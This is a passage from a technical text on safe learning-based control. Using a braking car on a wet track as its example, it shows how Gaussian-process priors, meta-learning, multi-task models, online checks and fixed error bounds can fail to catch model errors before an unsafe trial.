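The true residual lies 95 standard deviations from the prediction, so no usable multiplier would cover it. Adding the friction coefficient as an input solves the problem without any wet data. If the coefficient is 0.9 on the dry track and 0.5 on the wet one, and the kernel's lengthscale for it is 0.2, the two surfaces are two lengthscales apart. The dry measurements then have little influence on the wet prediction, and the interval returns almost to its starting width. But the controller needs the coefficient before it brakes, either from a sensor or from an estimate based on earlier driving.

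After 100 measurements on the wet track at the same speed and command, the two-input model predicts the average deceleration of the two surfaces, 5.85 m/s², with an even narrower interval that is wrong for both. The learner could drop its oldest data, as the controller for Hewing's underwater vehicle did. But replacing 100 points at 50 measurements a second takes two seconds, and by then the braking car has covered the 29.7 m to the obstacle.

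### Errors that show in the data

Some structural errors are easy to find if someone looks for them. The prediction errors for the pendulum modelled without friction grow steadily with velocity and reach three times the noise level at full speed, so a plot of errors against velocity would have revealed the missing friction term.

The wet track leaves no such trace in gentle driving. A simulator's errors near a machine's limits can be just as hard to detect. Suppose a simulator models the sideways force on a tyre as proportional to the slip angle, while the real force levels off like a hyperbolic tangent. When the simulator predicts a fifth of the maximum force, it is only 1% too high, so measurements from slow corners would support it, but when it predicts the full maximum, it is 31% too high.

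An unfamiliar task causes similar trouble for a learned prior. In *Meta-active Learning in Probabilistically-Safe Optimization*, Schrum, Connolly and colleagues (2020) train an algorithm on simulated aircraft with different kinds of damage, so that it learns which manoeuvres reveal most about how a newly damaged aircraft flies. They report a 97% likelihood of ending in a safe state, but they assume, as is common in meta-learning, that the new aircraft's damage comes from the same distribution as the training damage. To calculate safety, they also assume that the model's errors are Gaussian with a known mean and variance. A jammed rudder could break both assumptions if the training covered only damaged wings.

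### Why safe data contain no failures

A safe learner measures only where its model predicts safety. If the model is wrong outside that region, no measurement reveals the error until a trial goes badly.

Data from related tasks can make this worse. Suppose a company records the car on 20 days, some dry and some wet, and its drivers never brake harder than 4.9 m/s². The recordings from the two surfaces would then differ only by noise. A meta-learner trained on them would estimate little variation between days, and a method such as ALPaCA would start the next day with very narrow intervals for the residual. The intervals would also be narrow for hard braking if ALPaCA's features took similar values for hard and gentle braking. F-PACOH's penalty would widen the intervals for hard braking, but not beyond those of the plain GP.

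Failures can also be removed from the records later. If the company throws away the logs of cars that crashed, the remaining logs make the family of cars it builds look safer than it is.

A simulator can supply the missing failures, because a simulated crash does no damage. Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024) point out in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer* that data from a simulator need not respect the safety limit of the real task. In *Towards Safe Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization*, Lübsen, Hespe and Eichler (2023) let their algorithm try unsafe settings in simulation because the results help to locate the safety boundary. Simulated failures are useful only if the simulator fails at roughly the same settings as the machine, which the tyre example puts in doubt.

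### What a wrong prior can cost

Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, prove a limit on the damage. Their main example is Thompson sampling, an algorithm that draws a random function from the posterior before each trial and takes the action that is best for that function. Suppose tasks come from a prior P, but the algorithm uses another prior P′. Over H trials, its expected total reward then differs from what it would earn with P by at most

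2H² · TV(P, P′) · B

Here B is the range of the mean rewards, not the norm bound. TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities the two priors give to the same event. With 40 trials, rewards between 0 and 1 and a distance of 0.001, the loss is at most 3.2 out of a possible 40, or 8%.

The proof first shows that, on average, the wrong prior changes the probabilities of the actions at each trial by at most 2 TV(P, P′). Over H trials, the probability of any event in the whole run therefore changes by at most 2H · TV(P, P′). A run that turns out differently can lose at most HB, which gives the second factor of H. Simchowitz and colleagues also construct priors for which the loss reaches about a quarter of the bound, so in the worst case the loss grows with the square of the number of trials.

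For safety, the intermediate result matters more than the final one, because "at least one trial breaks the limit" is also an event. If the right prior leads to a violation with probability p, the wrong one does so with probability at most

p + 2H · TV(P, P′)

With the same numbers, the added term is 8 percentage points. A designer might accept losing 8% of the reward, but a violation probability of 0.1% could rise to 8.1%. The bound adds the same amount however rare the failure was, so a prior that is good enough for average reward can be useless for certifying that failures are rare. To limit the increase to one percentage point over 40 trials, the distance between the priors must be at most 0.000125. For a normal prior on a single number, the mean can then be off by only 0.0003 standard deviations.

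A GP prior is unlikely to meet this requirement. For 40 trials, both bounds are trivial when the total variation distance exceeds 0.0125. On a grid of 40,000 settings, an amplitude that is 1% too small gives a distance of about 0.84. The actual harm could still be small, because total variation also counts differences too fine for a few noisy trials to detect.

The theorem also requires that small changes in the posterior cause only small changes in the choice of action. An algorithm that bases each choice on n samples from the posterior qualifies, but the bounds become n times larger. Simchowitz and colleagues give a counterexample in which an algorithm always takes a certain action if that action has any prior probability of being best. SafeOpt's certificate has a similar threshold, so a slight change in the prior can switch a setting from forbidden to allowed.

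Learning the prior accurately enough takes many tasks. For Gaussian priors, the number of tasks proven to be sufficient grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between the learned and true priors, so halving that distance takes four times as many tasks. In a simulation with six actions and ten trials per task, an algorithm that learned both the mean and the covariance of the prior came close to the reward of one given the correct prior, after first spending 5,000 tasks on exploration. An algorithm that learned only the mean levelled off at a much lower reward. The Gaussian proof also assumes that the learner chooses its first two actions in each task at random. Recordings of cautious operation don't meet this condition, and an engineer can't try random actions on a machine that a single bad action might destroy.

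### Joint models of old and new tasks

Instead of treating old data as evidence about a prior, a learner can model the old and new tasks together and estimate how similar they are. The usual kernel multiplies the ordinary kernel by a covariance between tasks:

k((x, t), (x′, t′)) = Σ_tt′ k(x, x′)

where t and t′ number the tasks. With amplitude 1, Σ_tt′ is the correlation ρ between two different tasks. Suppose the old task had a safety margin of 1 at some setting, known almost exactly, and nobody has tried anything nearby on the new task. The model then predicts a margin of ρ with standard deviation √(1 − ρ²). With a multiplier of 2, the lower end of the interval is 0.03 for ρ = 0.9 and −0.4 for ρ = 0.8. The learner certifies the setting in the first case and rejects it in the second, so the certificate depends almost entirely on one estimated number.

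Taking this risk lets the learner cross unsafe gaps between safe regions. Li and colleagues prove that a single-task GP with a standard kernel cannot certify settings beyond a certain distance from its data. In their one-dimensional example, that limit is 0.56, and the second safe region is more than 0.7 away. A joint model certifies that region using data from the old task. In their experiments, the transfer method needed less data and reached several separate safe regions.

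The two functions in that example share a wave but differ in a smaller term. At x = 0.75, the old task has a margin of 0.14 and the new one a margin of −0.21. A learner that treated the tasks as identical would run an unsafe trial there, so the joint model has to keep enough uncertainty about how they differ.

Lübsen and colleagues account for uncertainty in the correlation. They extend Capone, Lederer and Hirche's method for unknown lengthscales so that the intervals cover every plausible correlation matrix. If ρ could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9, the designer can multiply the standard deviation for 0.5 by a further factor of 1.13. In the example above, this part of the interval alone would be about ±2, and the learner would not certify the setting.

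The theorem also adds a term to the multiplier for the uncertain posterior mean. This term is at least 2‖y‖/σ_n, where y is the vector of all measurements and σ_n is the noise level. For 16 measurements of size 1 and a noise level of 0.1, it is at least 80. In their experiments, Lübsen and colleagues set this term to zero and fixed β at 4, which gives a multiplier of 2 before the correction for the correlation. Their theorem does not cover this shortcut, but they argue that the full bound protects every task even though only the real machine needs protection.

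They tuned controllers for a simulated laser system modelled on one at the European XFEL, an X-ray laser facility. Each step used one trial on the main task and 15 on two imperfect models of it. The algorithm found the best settings at every level of model error they tested, although larger errors required more trials. It also beat two safe optimisers that used only the main task, but each step took twice the computing time of an ordinary multi-task method. All the tests were in simulation, and the hidden error was a change in the disturbance model's parameters, not a missing effect.

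The correlation is hard to estimate in practice. *Pitfalls and Remedies for Multi-Task Bayesian Optimization* (2026) finds that even a small constant offset between tasks can ruin the estimate, and recommends giving each task its own mean and scale within the model and allowing only positive correlations. Repeating old settings on the new task also helps, but leaves less of the new task explored. A safe learner can repeat only the old settings it has certified.

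This restriction determines which errors a joint model can detect. If the new task differs within the safe set, a few trials there will lower the estimated correlation, and learning slows somewhat. On the wet track, gentle braking gives the same results as on the dry one, so the estimated correlation rises towards 1. At ρ = 0.99 and a multiplier of 3, the interval for hard braking is about ±0.4 m/s², but the error is 1.9 m/s². The joint model would detect the difference only after the car had braked too late.

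### Training for reliable intervals

Trust-Bayes, the method in *Bayesian meta learning for trustworthy uncertainty quantification*, is meant to catch overconfidence before the new task begins. It fits a prior to the old tasks while requiring the prior's intervals to contain a set share of held-out values. This requirement applies both before and after the model receives data from a task, which suits safe exploration because the first trial relies on the prior alone.

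With n old tasks and plenty of held-out measurements in each, the guaranteed coverage is the largest value over γ of

(1 − 2γ)(ĉ − √(ln(2/γ)/(2n)))

where ĉ is the observed share of held-out values inside their intervals and γ lies between 0 and 0.5. Even if every held-out value is inside, a guarantee of 95% coverage takes about 1,600 tasks, and one of 99% about 50,000. Much of this comes from the proof being loose. If an engineer checked one random value from each of 59 tasks and all were inside their intervals, that would already support 95% coverage with 95% confidence.

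The theorem applies to a prior fixed in advance, but the method, like SaMBO's kernel search, chooses a prior because it passes on the same tasks used to test it. Intervals are wider and exploration is slower, and a designer can measure this loss of performance before deployment.

The coverage is also an average over random tasks and inputs from the same distribution as the old ones, so the uncovered 5% could all lie near the safety limit. As with SaMBO's test, cautious recordings provide little evidence about that region.

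### Checking the model while the machine runs

An online check compares each measurement with the interval that the model predicted for it. If too many measurements fall outside, the controller stops relying on the model. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) includes such a check. Its safety controller computes the states from which it can keep the machine safe despite any disturbance within the learned interval. A learning algorithm can choose any action while the machine is inside that region. The safety controller takes over at the boundary, or when new observations reduce confidence in the model.

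The team tested the framework on a real quadrotor as it learned to fly by reinforcement learning. The drone never crashed, and it moved away when they introduced a strong disturbance in flight. The safety analysis treated the drone as a point mass, so the result is encouraging for cases where the model leaves out much of the physics.

A check of this kind can catch any error that affects the measurements, including errors from omitted inputs and unfamiliar tasks. On the wet track, the error is large. The first hard-braking measurement is 9.5 noise standard deviations from the prediction, so a controller running at 50 Hz would detect the error within 0.02 seconds. Smaller errors take longer to distinguish from noise. An alarm set at two standard deviations would go off by chance about twice a second, while one set at four would do so about every five minutes. To detect an error of half a standard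 deviation at the four-standard-deviation threshold, the controller has to average 64 measurements, which takes 1.3 seconds.

However, even the fastest warning comes too late, because the car begins to brake 29.7 m from the obstacle and needs 40.8 m to stop. The check protects the car only if the controller always keeps enough room to recover from the largest error it might discover. Here, that means braking at least 11 m earlier on every approach. Handing over to a safe policy requires the same room, because that policy also has to stop on the wet track.

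The car could instead test its brakes on an empty stretch. Castañeda and colleagues' controller does something similar when its estimates of the effect of braking are too uncertain. On the wet track, though, the GP's uncertainty about braking is already low, so that rule would not trigger a test. The engineer would have to schedule tests regardless of the GP's uncertainty, with braking hard enough to exceed the wet limit, and each test would slow the car.

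### Keeping safety separate from performance

A more conservative design keeps the learned model out of safety decisions. *Provably Safe and Robust Learning-Based Model Predictive Control* (Aswani, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2013) describes a controller that uses a learned model to predict how well a plan will perform, and an approximate model with a fixed error bound to check that the same inputs keep the machine within its limits. If the learned model is wrong, the machine may perform poorly, but it stays safe as long as the fixed bound holds. This protection involves no delay because it does not depend on detecting the error.

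The drawback of a fixed bound is that learning never narrows the safety margin. To be safe on wet tracks, the braking car has to start braking at 40.8 m on dry days too, when 29.4 m would be enough. If the bound also had to cover ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the distance would be 204 m.

Gahlawat, Lakshmanan and colleagues (2020), in *Contraction L1-Adaptive Control using Gaussian Processes*, try to recover some of this performance. Their model of the machine is

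dx/dt = f(x) + B(x)(u + h(t, x))

where f and B are known and h is an unknown disturbance that acts in the same way as the control. One part of the controller steers the state back towards the planned path. Another part, the L1-adaptive controller, runs a prediction alongside the machine, attributes the difference to h and cancels it through a low-pass filter. If the designer supplies valid limits on the size of h and on how fast it changes, the machine stays within a tube of known radius around the plan. This guarantee needs no learning. A faster filter gives a narrower tube but leaves the controller less robust.

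A GP then learns h, so the adaptive controller only has to cancel what remains. In simulation, a six-state drone flew 20 m through obstacles.

| Data | Tube radius | Flight time | Basis of the guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | about 27 s | the designer's limits on h |
| 25 points | 0.35 | 16 s | GP intervals |
| 100 points | 0.10 | 14 s | GP intervals |

Flying without relying on the GP therefore took almost twice as long. With the widest tube, the drone could tilt by only about 11°, although its limit was 45°.

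The learned model's quality has no effect on safety in the first row, which fits Gahlawat and colleagues' description of the two as independent. In the other two rows, however, the narrower tube comes from the GP's error bounds, which assume that h is a random draw from a GP with a known kernel. If that assumption is correct, the guarantee holds with probability 90%. If the GP left out an input, the drone could drift out of the narrow tube while staying within the wide one, and hit an obstacle between the two. A designer who wants safety to be independent of the learned model has to plan with the wide tube and use the model only to choose among the plans that fit.

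The team assumed a maximum disturbance of 2.0, and the true maximum was 1.53, so the experiment did not test what happens when the bound is wrong. The GP's data also came from points spread across the whole state space, not from flights that the controller had already certified.

Even the wide tube depends on the form of the equation, in which the disturbance h may vary with time and state but not with the control. On the wet track, the braking shortfall depends on the command. It is 2.1 m/s² when the controller commands 7 m/s², and 4.1 m/s² when it commands 9 m/s². An adaptive controller would respond to the shortfall by commanding harder braking, but the car would still slow at only 4.9 m/s².
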